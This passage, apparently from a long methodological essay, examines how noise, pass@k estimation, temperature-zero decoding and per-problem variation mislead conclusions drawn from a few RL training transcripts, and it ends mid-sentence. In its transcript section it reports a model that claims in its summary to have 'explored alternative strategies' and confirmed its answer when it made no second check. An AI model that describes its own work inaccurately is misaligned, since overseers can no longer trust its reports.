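Other researchers examine the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Variation among these states may reflect the variety of the model's reasoning. A common measure of this variation is effective rank, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is now the share of the total variation that lies along each independent direction. If the states vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is 10.

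Two studies that use effective rank seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that effective rank falls during RLVR, which they associate with less varied output. In *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that it rises with performance when measured across a whole dataset. They argue that the supposed trade-off between exploring and exploiting may come from measuring at the token level.

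These results may not conflict, because the states come from different texts. Li and colleagues took the state at the last token of each of 15,000 passages of web text, while Huang and colleagues used states from the model's own answers. Combining the states differently can also reverse a result. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) studied small networks that don't process language and found an effective rank of about 1 after averaging over positions, but 8 to 11 when it kept the positions separate.

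Hidden states also vary with topic, notation and position in the text. A rise in effective rank may mean that the model is using more solution methods, but someone would have to check the answers to confirm this.

### Early in an answer or early in training

The phrase "explore early, exploit late" also has an established use unrelated to checkpoints. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), applies it within a single answer. Token entropy tends to shrink as an answer goes on, and in an experiment on multiple-choice questions, branching into several continuations early gave better majority-vote accuracy than branching late. Yang's sampling method therefore starts each answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the text grows.

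This schedule restarts with every answer, so a model at training step 800 begins its next answer at the same high temperature as a model at step 50. The principle is therefore compatible with a policy that either spreads or narrows over training. Citing it to support a claim about training confuses the position in the answer with the step in the run.

*Parallel-R1* involves both exploring and exploiting. During training, parallel blocks moved towards the end of the answer. Zheng and colleagues measured each block's position by dividing the token position at which it starts by the length of the whole answer.

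The curve therefore shows only relative position, which can change even if a block starts at the same token. A block that starts at token 300 of a 1,000-token answer is 30 per cent of the way through. If the text after it shrinks by 500 tokens, it is 60 per cent of the way through.

The average may also cover a changing set of answers, because only answers with a block have a position to measure. After the initial stage, in which the model imitated examples, 95.6 per cent of answers contained a block, compared with 27.3 per cent for the best-performing final model. Suppose half the blocks start 20 per cent of the way through an answer and half start 80 per cent of the way through, for an average of 50 per cent. If the model stops writing the early blocks, the average rises to 80 per cent even though the remaining blocks start where they did before.

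### What the two transcripts contain

Zheng and colleagues present an early transcript as exploration and a late one as verification. Both answer the same problem, so the differences between them can't be due to different problems. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 equals b + 7 and 97 equals 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must also divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. Both transcripts reach the correct sum, 70.

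In the early transcript, the block comes before the model has a solution and contains two attempts. The first finds 21 and 49. The second expands a product incorrectly and finds no valid bases, although the caption says that both attempts converge on the correct answer. Although this transcript was chosen to illustrate exploration, it also includes an explicit verification after the block. There, the model solves the problem again by the short argument above, then substitutes both bases into the original condition and confirms that 196 ÷ 28 = 7 and 448 ÷ 56 = 8.

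In the late transcript, the model finds 70 by the short argument and then opens a block with two paths. In one, it notes that the digits 7 and 9 are allowed in any base above 9. In the other, it proposes solving 9b + 7 = k(b + 7), but writes that it is simpler to compute the remainder "directly as above". Neither path includes a second calculation to check the result, yet the model writes in its summary that the block "explored alternative strategies" and confirmed the answer.

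"Exploration" fits the early block reasonably well, but "verification" is a generous description of the late one. The prompt tells the model to insert a block wherever a step may benefit from several perspectives, and the model can follow that instruction after it has answered, with little risk of spoiling a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues also call the late strategy risk-averse, but they assume it serves to check the result. Some late blocks may just be left over from earlier training. Hu and colleagues cite work in which reflection within an answer was mostly confirmatory and rarely changed the final result. Counting how often late blocks correct a wrong answer would show whether they do any useful checking.

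### What sways a reader

A person or model labeling a transcript can be influenced by features that have little to do with method. Length is probably the most important, because longer answers have more room for second attempts and reflective words. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between answer length and its measure of exploration within an answer. As the answers grew, an increasing share of the extra text was repetition.

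Formatting can mislead in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues' model encloses each line of reasoning in tags labelled "Path", a format it learned by imitating examples. Two tagged paths look like two strategies, even when one is just a remark about digits.

Readers also usually know which checkpoint wrote each answer. Someone who expects early exploration may see the same failed second attempt as a search at step 50 and a check at step 800. Lee and colleagues' annotators had a written definition and no checkpoint labels, yet they still disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, so expectations could easily influence how readers classify borderline cases. Hiding the step number from readers is a simple precaution.

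How a reader interprets the two transcripts from *Parallel-R1* could depend heavily on their captions. If the captions were swapped, a reader could cite the substitution of 21 and 49 as evidence that the model was verifying in the first answer, and the words "explored alternative strategies" as evidence that it was exploring in the second.

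## How much a few answers per checkpoint can show

A correctly classified transcript is still only one of many answers the checkpoint could have given. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three correct programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. All three look competent, and nobody could guess from them that Codex solves the first task in 90 per cent of attempts, the second in 17 per cent and the third in 0.5 per cent.

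Sampling an answer to one problem from one checkpoint is like tossing a coin with an unknown bias, where the chance of heads is the solve rate.

### An improvement without any learning

Suppose the solve rate on the subset problem is 0.5 at all four checkpoints, so the model gets no better at it between steps 50 and 800. With one answer per checkpoint, there are 16 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. In three of them, the model fails at the first one, two or three checkpoints and succeeds at the rest, which looks like a clean switch from wrong to right. The probability of such a sequence is 3/16, or about 19 per cent. The invented case, with a wrong answer at step 50 and right answers afterwards, is one of these three.

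The exact solve rate matters little here. At a constant 0.3 or 0.7, the probability of a clean switch is still about 17 per cent. If the model improves, with solve rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is 54 per cent. A clean switch is therefore some evidence of learning, but it is only about three times as likely with this large improvement as with none.

This matters because models solve many problems on some attempts and fail them on others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding models ten times each on 500 tasks that involve fixing real software. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent in all five. So on about 37 per cent of the tasks, the same model with the same settings produced both failures and successes. If a failure and a success on one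 of these tasks were labelled "early" and "late", they would look like convincing evidence of learning, even though the model had not changed.

### How many answers are enough

With 4 correct answers out of 8, the best estimate of the solve rate is 0.5. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.22 to 0.78. If there is only one answer and it is correct, the interval is 0.21 to 1. Eight answers are enough to tell the extremes apart, since the interval is 0 to 0.32 when all are wrong and 0.68 to 1 when all are right.

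Detecting a change is harder because both solve rates are uncertain. The table shows roughly how many answers are needed at each of two checkpoints for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference with a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Early solve rate | Late solve rate | Answers per checkpoint |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 97 |
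| 0.45 | 0.55 | 392 |

With only eight answers per checkpoint, the same test would detect a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 about one time in six. In 28 per cent of such comparisons, the later checkpoint would get no more answers right than the earlier one.

Benchmark averages need fewer answers per problem because chance errors on different problems partly cancel. With one answer to each of 500 problems, sampling the answers gives the average a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, a second answer to every question reduces the variance of the average by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

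Researchers studying a single problem can't average over other questions, so they usually sample more answers. When the whole answer is one token, such as "true" or "false", they can instead read its probability directly from the model. That doesn't work when the model reasons at length first, because the final answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

### Estimating pass@k for one problem

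Pass@k needs even more data when k is large. With c correct answers out of n, the usual estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced, is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of size a, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain no correct answer.

Using the observed solve rate, c/n, as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose the true solve rate is 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 75 per cent, and a researcher estimates pass@2 from two answers. The simple estimate is 0 if neither answer is correct (a quarter of the time), 75 per cent if one is (half the time) and 100 per cent if both are (a quarter of the time), which averages 62.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 100 per cent whenever at least one answer is correct, so its average is the true 75 per cent.

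An estimator can be right on average and still be far off in a single case. Chen and colleagues sampled 200 answers per problem for values of k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, recommends sampling two to four times k answers. That recommendation is for averages over a benchmark, and estimates for a single problem can still vary widely.

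For example, suppose a researcher samples 64 answers to a problem with a solve rate of 2 per cent. The true pass@32 is about 48 per cent, but 27 per cent of the time the sample contains no correct answers and the estimate is 0. One correct answer gives an estimate of 50 per cent, and two give 75 per cent. The problem's pass@32 learning curve could swing between these values without any change in the model. For the hardest of the three Codex tasks, even 200 attempts would contain no correct program 37 per cent of the time.

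The pass@k estimator is undefined with fewer than k answers. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues avoid this problem in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) by estimating how solve rates are distributed across a whole benchmark. They give more attempts to the hardest problems, because at large k the result depends almost entirely on solve rates close to zero. Their method can predict how many problems a model would eventually solve, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular problem with no correct answers in the sample is among them.

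All of these calculations also require independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises counting the test cases for one program as separate attempts. In the regex-chess case, the step-120 program passed all four tests, but this counts as one attempt.

### The same arithmetic for behaviours

A behaviour such as trying a second method also has a rate at each checkpoint. If the model does this in half its answers throughout training, there is a 3/16 chance that one answer from each of four checkpoints will show a clean switch from trying a second method to not trying one.

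Readers usually notice more than one behaviour, and may also look at whether the model checks its result, makes a plan, works through small cases or uses the shortest method. If these five behaviours are independent and each has a constant rate of one half, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will switch cleanly in either direction across four transcripts and could be reported as a change.

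A small sample is also weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. If the behaviour doesn't appear in n answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rule of thumb that works well for samples of more than about 30. The annotators who checked d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's detector found no missed reasoning shifts in 100 answers without a cue word, so the true rate in such answers could still be up to about 3 per cent. The detector found shifts in only 1.5 to 5 per cent of mathematics answers, so it could be missing about as many shifts as it finds.

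Labelling errors raise the number of answers needed. If a judge mislabels 10 per cent of answers in each direction, a fall in the true rate from 0.6 to 0.4 looks like a fall from 0.58 to 0.42. Detecting it takes about 153 answers per checkpoint instead of 97. More answers won't help if the judge's errors change during training, for example because later answers are longer.

### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

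Setting the temperature to zero hides the solve rate, although it seems to remove the randomness by making the sampling program always take the most probable token.

Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question with one token, and over four checkpoints the probability of the correct token rises from 0.44 to 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56. At temperature zero, the model gives two wrong answers and then two right ones, so a steady rise looks sudden. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason. Lowering it can also bias a benchmark average. In one of Miller's examples, solve rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, so the true average is 67 per cent, but the score at temperature zero is 75 per cent.

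In a longer answer, the whole approach can change in the same way. Suppose the probability that the model starts the subset problem by listing subsets falls from 40 to 38 per cent, while the probability that it starts with the recursion rises from 38 to 40 per cent. The temperature-zero transcript would switch from listing subsets to the recursion, although a sample of ordinary answers would look almost the same as before. At both checkpoints, the transcript would also show an opening that the model uses in only 40 per cent of ordinary answers.

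Sampling at temperature zero can even reverse the apparent effect of training. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested both models with two different programs that connected them to their tools. With one program, Qwen3-32B solved 23.9 per cent of tasks and DeepSWE-preview 34.4 per cent at the temperatures the models' developers recommend, but at temperature zero they solved 22.3 and 19.2 per cent. Each figure is an average over ten runs, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. With the other program, DeepSWE-preview stayed ahead at both settings.

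The output at temperature zero isn't fully repeatable either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the order can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

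Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show this happening in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. They tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or almost three of the 30 problems. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on that test. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two common 16-bit formats changed the output for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

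Small differences like these can change the outcome of a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". After "Let me search", the model searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. After "Let me check", it searched a whole directory and succeeded. If these transcripts came from different checkpoints, they would look like good evidence that training had taught the model to explore more widely.

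### Sudden jumps from pass/fail scoring

A similar problem arose in the debate over emergent abilities, which researchers defined as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many apparent jumps came from the scoring method. If each of an answer's L tokens is independently correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.97 raises accuracy from 3 per cent to 11, 35 and 74 per cent, so steady improvement in p looks like a late, sharp rise in accuracy.

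Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on multiplication and addition with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but a score based on how many tokens were wrong improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models performed above chance, so some of the models' apparent inability had come from test sets too small to detect a low success rate.

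The same formula can apply to checkpoints. If a solution has ten steps that must all be right, its solve rate can stay near zero while the model becomes steadily more reliable at each step. Sampling hundreds of answers would measure the solve rate accurately but wouldn't show this earlier progress. Researchers need a finer measure to see it, such as the share of correct steps.

Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed three models through checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. On two collections of exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2, and then accuracy climbed gradually. The probability assigned to the correct option, which is a continuous measure rather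 than a pass/fail one, had the same turning point. The Brier score, also continuous, started to improve earlier, but the researchers argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the results split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures, even with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. A jump between two models can therefore be real even though its timing depends partly on chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

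### How noisy whole benchmarks are

Scores on small benchmarks are also noisy, though less so than results on a single problem. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds each. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, and the values in their main table are all below that.

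Changing the temperature also shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens, shifted it by up to 8. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME score by as much as 8 points. Leaving out the expected prompt format lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions. If any of these conditions changes between an early and a late checkpoint, the difference in their scores may not come from training alone.

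Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. They retested models made by further reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and most showed no significant improvement over that version. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent, scored between 28.9 and 31.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7 per cent for the model they were trained from.

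Larger and newer tests are noisy too. In Bjarnason and colleagues' 2026 study, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though each run covered 500 tasks. With the typical noise they measured, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Averaging over repeated answers can make a benchmark score very stable. Lambert reports in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that, during the development of Olmo 3, scores on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points when each score averaged 32 answers per problem. But with 32 answers, the score on any one problem still has a standard error of up to 9 points, so the benchmark's learning curve can look smooth while the curves for individual problems fluctuate by chance.

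## How much learning curves differ between problems and training runs

With enough answers, the team in the invented case could measure the solve rate on the subset problem almost exactly at every checkpoint. If the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the team would know that this run made the model much better at this problem. But the team would still have little idea whether the solve rate on the next problem in the benchmark rose by 60 points, rose by 5, or fell.

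### What more answers can't fix

Suppose the team wants to know the average change in solve rate between two checkpoints, across all problems and all training runs of this kind. It draws n problems at random, trains the model R times, and samples k answers to each problem at both checkpoints of every run. The variance of its estimate, which is the square of the standard error, is roughly:

problem variance/n + run variance/R + sampling variance/(nRk)

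Problem variance measures how much the true change differs between problems, and run variance measures how much the average change differs between runs. Sampling variance comes from the random draws that produce each answer. Only the sampling variance is divided by k, so extra answers can't reduce the rest of the error. With a single problem, n is 1, so the error includes the full problem variance.

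The table assumes that true changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across problems and 3 points across runs, and that solve rates are close to 50 per cent. Every row uses a total of 800 answers per checkpoint.

| Problems | Runs | Answers per problem in each run | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 800 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
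| 100 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

With 800 answers to one problem, the standard error is 20.4 points, and even an unlimited number of answers would only lower it to 20.2. Spreading the 800 answers over 100 problems lowers it to 4.4. Beyond 100 problems, adding runs matters more than adding problems, and 800 problems in one run give a less precise estimate than 100 problems in four runs.

If the team only wanted to describe the subset problem in this run, sampling variance would be the only concern and 800 answers would be plenty. Problem variance and run variance also matter when the team uses the caption to make a claim about models in general.

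### When every problem shows the pattern

Some claims are about how common a pattern is rather than about an average change. Suppose the team draws n problems at random and the model switches from several methods to one on all of them. If the model makes this switch on a share q of all problems, the chance of that result is q^n. The lower 95 per cent confidence limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, or 0.05^(1/n).

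If only one problem is examined and it shows the pattern, the lower limit is 5 per cent, so the pattern could still be absent from 19 problems out of 20. The limit rises to 37 per cent with three cases out of three, 74 per cent with ten out of ten, and 95 per cent with 59 out of 59. If one of the ten problems does not show the pattern, the limit falls from 74 to about 61 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the team drew the problems at random and classified each one correctly. It also applies to training runs, so a pattern that appears in three runs out of three might still occur in only 37 per cent of runs.

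### The curves of 1,495 problems

The bound only describes what a few cases can't rule out. To measure how much curves differ, researchers have to follow many problems through the same run. The studies that do this mostly track solve rates, so they don't directly measure how much a habit such as trying several methods varies between problems.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They followed 1,495 of the training problems through 14 checkpoints of one run and sampled 32 answers to each problem at each checkpoint. The average solve rate rose from 65.5 to 79.8 per cent. The gap between a problem's highest and lowest solve rate averaged 27.7 points, and it was at least 25 points for 54.7 per cent of the problems.

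Many curves also went up and down. When changes of less than 12.5 points between checkpoints are ignored, the curves for 53.4 per cent of the problems reversed direction at least once. This figure depends heavily on the threshold. It was 87.0 per cent at 6.25 points and 5.0 per cent at 25.

Sampling noise can produce much of this. If a problem has a constant solve rate of 50 per cent and each estimate uses 32 answers, the highest of 14 estimates will exceed the lowest by about 30 points on average. That is more than the average gap in the study. At a constant 80 per cent, the expected gap is about 24 points, and at 95 per cent, about 13. Most of the GSM8K problems had solve rates above 50 per cent, so noise can't explain the whole average gap, but it could plausibly explain more than half.

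The reversals are even weaker evidence. A problem with a constant solve rate of 50 per cent would show, from noise alone, about five changes of 12.5 points or more across the 13 intervals between checkpoints, usually including a reversal. Even the 25-point threshold is only two standard deviations of the noise in a change, so the remaining 5 per cent could be mostly chance.

The ranking of the problems is clearer evidence that their solve rates improved differently. If they had all improved in the same way, only noise would have changed the order. The rank correlation between starting and later solve rates was 0.93 after 100 steps and 0.81 at the end. Noise affects both figures, so most of the later drop probably reflects real differences in learning. Still, problems that were hard at the start usually remained among the harder ones.

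Li, Chen and Lu also looked at 270 problems that started with solve rates between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. Only 56 of them were in that range at the end. Many would have left the range even if all 270 had improved by the same amount, so the drop does not by itself show great instability.

### Six shapes of curve

In a different model, the shapes varied more obviously. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 20 passes through 2,048 mathematics tasks, with 16 answers to each task on every pass. They then sorted the tasks into six profiles. In simplified form, the solve rate:

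- rose steadily by more than 40 points
- rose more gradually, or erratically
- stayed roughly flat
- was above 90 per cent from the start
- was still below 10 per cent at the end
- fell by more than 5 points.

Only about 41 per cent of the tasks fell into the first three profiles, which include the flat curves, so at most 41 per cent gained more than 15 points. A task drawn at random from this pool would more often than not show little or no improvement, although the model as a whole was learning.

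The boundaries are partly arbitrary, and noise must have put some tasks on the wrong side of them. For a task with a solve rate near 50 per cent, the difference between five-pass averages at the start and end of training would still have a standard error of about 8 points, so a measured fall of just over 5 points could easily be noise around a flat curve.

### Easy problems usually improve more

Learning curves differ partly because some problems are harder for the model at the start. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (2026), Noukhovitch splits the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME into three groups by how often an Olmo 3 base model solved them before reinforcement learning. The hard group contained the questions that the model failed in all 32 attempts. The average solve rate was 3.8 per cent in the medium group and 22.7 per cent in the easy group.

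The benchmark average rose steadily during training, but most of the increase came from the easy group. At the end of training, most questions in the hard group still had no correct answer in 32 attempts. A case study of an easy question would have shown a much larger improvement than the average, while one of a hard question would probably have shown none.

Some of this contrast comes from measuring learning in percentage points. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4 on every problem. Solve rates then rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent, from 3.8 to 22.6, from 22.7 to 68.5 and from 95 to 99.3. The gains range from less than 1 point to nearly 46, even though the odds rose by the same factor on every problem.

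*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) distinguishes a shift, which improves performance equally on all problems, from a stretch, which changes it by different amounts on easy and hard problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, GRPO produced a large shift but also improved performance more on easy tasks than on hard ones. Two alternative methods that give hard problems more weight mostly avoided this stretch. The larger gains on easy problems therefore depend on the training algorithm.

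Training a model only on hard problems doesn't necessarily help them catch up with easier ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided problems from MATH into subsets by difficulty and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each. They had already removed the problems that their final model couldn't solve, but training still produced clear improvement only on the easier subsets.

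### Problems that stay unlearned despite rewards

A model may fail to improve on a hard problem simply because it never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, excluded such problems and studied those with initial solve rates above zero but below 10 per cent. They called a problem unlearnable if its solve rate was still below 10 per cent when performance on a separate set of problems levelled off.

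Each of three models was trained three times, and a problem counted as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The table shows the share of the hard problems in each group. The last column covers the remaining problems, which the model learned in only one or two of the three runs.

| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | No correct answer in at least one run | Runs disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
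| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, more than 40 per cent of the problems that had earned a reward in every run counted as unlearnable in some runs but not in others. A case study of one of these problems could show successful learning or complete failure depending on the seed. Some of this variation must be measurement error. With 32 answers, a problem whose true final solve rate is exactly 10 per cent will count as unlearnable about 60 per cent of the time, so two evaluations of the same checkpoint would often give different results.

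The evidence that some problems are unlearnable is stronger because three runs had to agree. Chen, He and Zhao also tried to make those problems learnable. In one test, they made sure every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. The model still improved on the learnable problems, though more slowly, but it did not improve on the unlearnable ones. Loosening the usual limits on how far an update can change the model made no difference either.

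"Unlearnable" may still be too strong. With longer training, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on the separate set fell, so the classification depends partly on when the run stops.

### Problems that models seem to forget

Models get worse at some problems while their average accuracy improves. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenR1-7B's answers on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, with those of the model it was trained from. Accuracy rose from 42.5 to 56.6 per cent. Of all the questions, 23.3 per cent went from wrong to right, and 9.2 per cent went from right to wrong.

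They then trained three Qwen2.5 models themselves, saved eight checkpoints from each run, and looked for questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the final one did not. They call this temporal forgetting. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, as percentages of all questions.

| Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | "Forgotten" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
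| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

These figures don't show how much the model actually forgot, because they rest on one temperature-zero answer per checkpoint. GPQA-Diamond's science questions have four options each, so if a model guessed at random at all eight checkpoints, 65 per cent of the questions would count as forgotten. The highest forgetting scores in the study all come from this benchmark, where a guess is most likely to be right.

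Guessing is a poor explanation for the scores on TheoremQA, which were still 21.9 and 20.4 per cent for two of the models, because its 800 questions have no answer options. But chance can still look like forgetting, since a problem with a constant solve rate of 50 per cent would count as forgotten about half the time if the answers at different checkpoints were independent.

Solve rates are better evidence. Li, Xu and colleagues show them for ten questions from the 2024 AIME at six checkpoints. On one question, the rate rose from 62 to 78 per cent by the fourth checkpoint, then fell to 47 per cent by the sixth. A 31-point fall is hard to attribute to chance when each rate comes from dozens of answers, although this was the largest fall among the ten questions.

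Dividing 64 attempts among the eight checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, instead of taking all 64 from the last one, raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 points, or almost six problems out of 30. This shows that earlier checkpoints could solve problems that the final one rarely did, since dividing the attempts would have made no difference if every checkpoint had the same solve rate on each problem. It doesn't show that solve rates on individual problems repeatedly rose and fell, because a single decline late in training would have had the same effect.

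### How practice on one problem changes another

Problems have different curves partly because they share one set of weights. When the model practises on problem A, the update moves the weights in a direction called the gradient of A, or g_A, which makes correct answers to A more likely. If the size of the step is η, the resulting change in the model's expected reward on another problem, B, is roughly:

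η g_A · g_B

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on A improves performance on B. When they are at right angles, performance on B hardly changes, and when they point in opposing directions, it gets worse. The approximation holds for small steps, and a real update adds up the effects of many problems.

Chen, He and Zhao measured the directions of these gradients for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took 100 problems from each group, sampled 1,000 answers to each problem from the untrained model, and calculated gradients from the correct answers. Gradients for the easy problems pointed in very similar directions. Gradients for the unlearnable problems bore little similarity to any others, including each other. Training on most of the training set would therefore improve the model's performance on the easy problems together, but barely change it on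 each unlearnable problem.

This matters most for benchmark problems, because a model normally improves on them only by training on other problems. If a benchmark problem's gradient resembles those of most training problems, its curve should follow the average fairly closely. Otherwise, the curve may stay flat or fall. Readers can't tell from a transcript which kind of problem it shows.

Transfer between problems can be strong. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, the average solve rate on SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model had never trained on rose from 44 to 77 per cent, about as much as on the tasks it had trained on. Transfer seems much weaker in the GSM8K study. Scores on its tracked training problems rose 14 points, but the best test scores from three ordinary GRPO runs were only about 3 points above the untrained model's 61.4 per cent. This gap is surprising because each training problem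 came up only once in a run, so differences in how the researchers tested the two sets may also have contributed.

Training can also make a model worse at solving problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared models after 512 training steps by the share of problems each could solve within 128 attempts. On OlympiadBench, this share fell from 68.8 to 66.4 per cent for the model trained on easy problems and rose to 69.9 per cent for the one trained on hard problems. The rise is only about a point and could be noise.

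Longer training on the hard problems produced a sharper contrast. Between 512 and 2,048 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell as it got worse at easy problems, while it solved more and more of the problems that the base model had never solved. The same run could therefore illustrate steady learning or steady forgetting, depending on which group a problem was chosen from.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the bias towards easy problems to how little reinforcement learning changes the model. They approximated several trained models with linear functions of the weights, using the starting weights and the gradients at that point. The approximations gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the models trained with reinforcement learning, but very different ones from the models trained by imitation. If this holds generally, the starting model largely determines which problems will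 improve together, and different runs from the same starting model should favour many of the same problems.

### What a second run would repeat

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested how closely training runs agree by comparing 18 trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Eight came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Various groups had trained most of them with their own data and algorithms, so the runs differed in much more than their random seeds.

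The main analysis covered competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10 per cent of attempts, which left 156 problems for the DeepSeek model and 249 for the Qwen model. Duan sampled 64 answers to each problem from every trained version and calculated how much the solve rate had risen.

Within any one run, some problems gained much more than others. For the Qwen model, 36 per cent of the variance in gains was shared between independent runs, 7 per cent was sampling noise, and the remaining 57 per cent was specific to the run. For the DeepSeek model, the shares were 28, 5 and 67 per cent. A problem that gained more than others in one run would therefore tend to do so in a second run, but the size of its gain could differ greatly, however many answers were sampled.

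Duan also reports a "noise ceiling" of about 0.9 for both models, which sounds like much closer agreement. The ceiling is the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach with the average gain over several runs, and averaging cancels much of what is specific to each run. With eight independent runs and a shared portion of 0.36, the shared portion of the average is:

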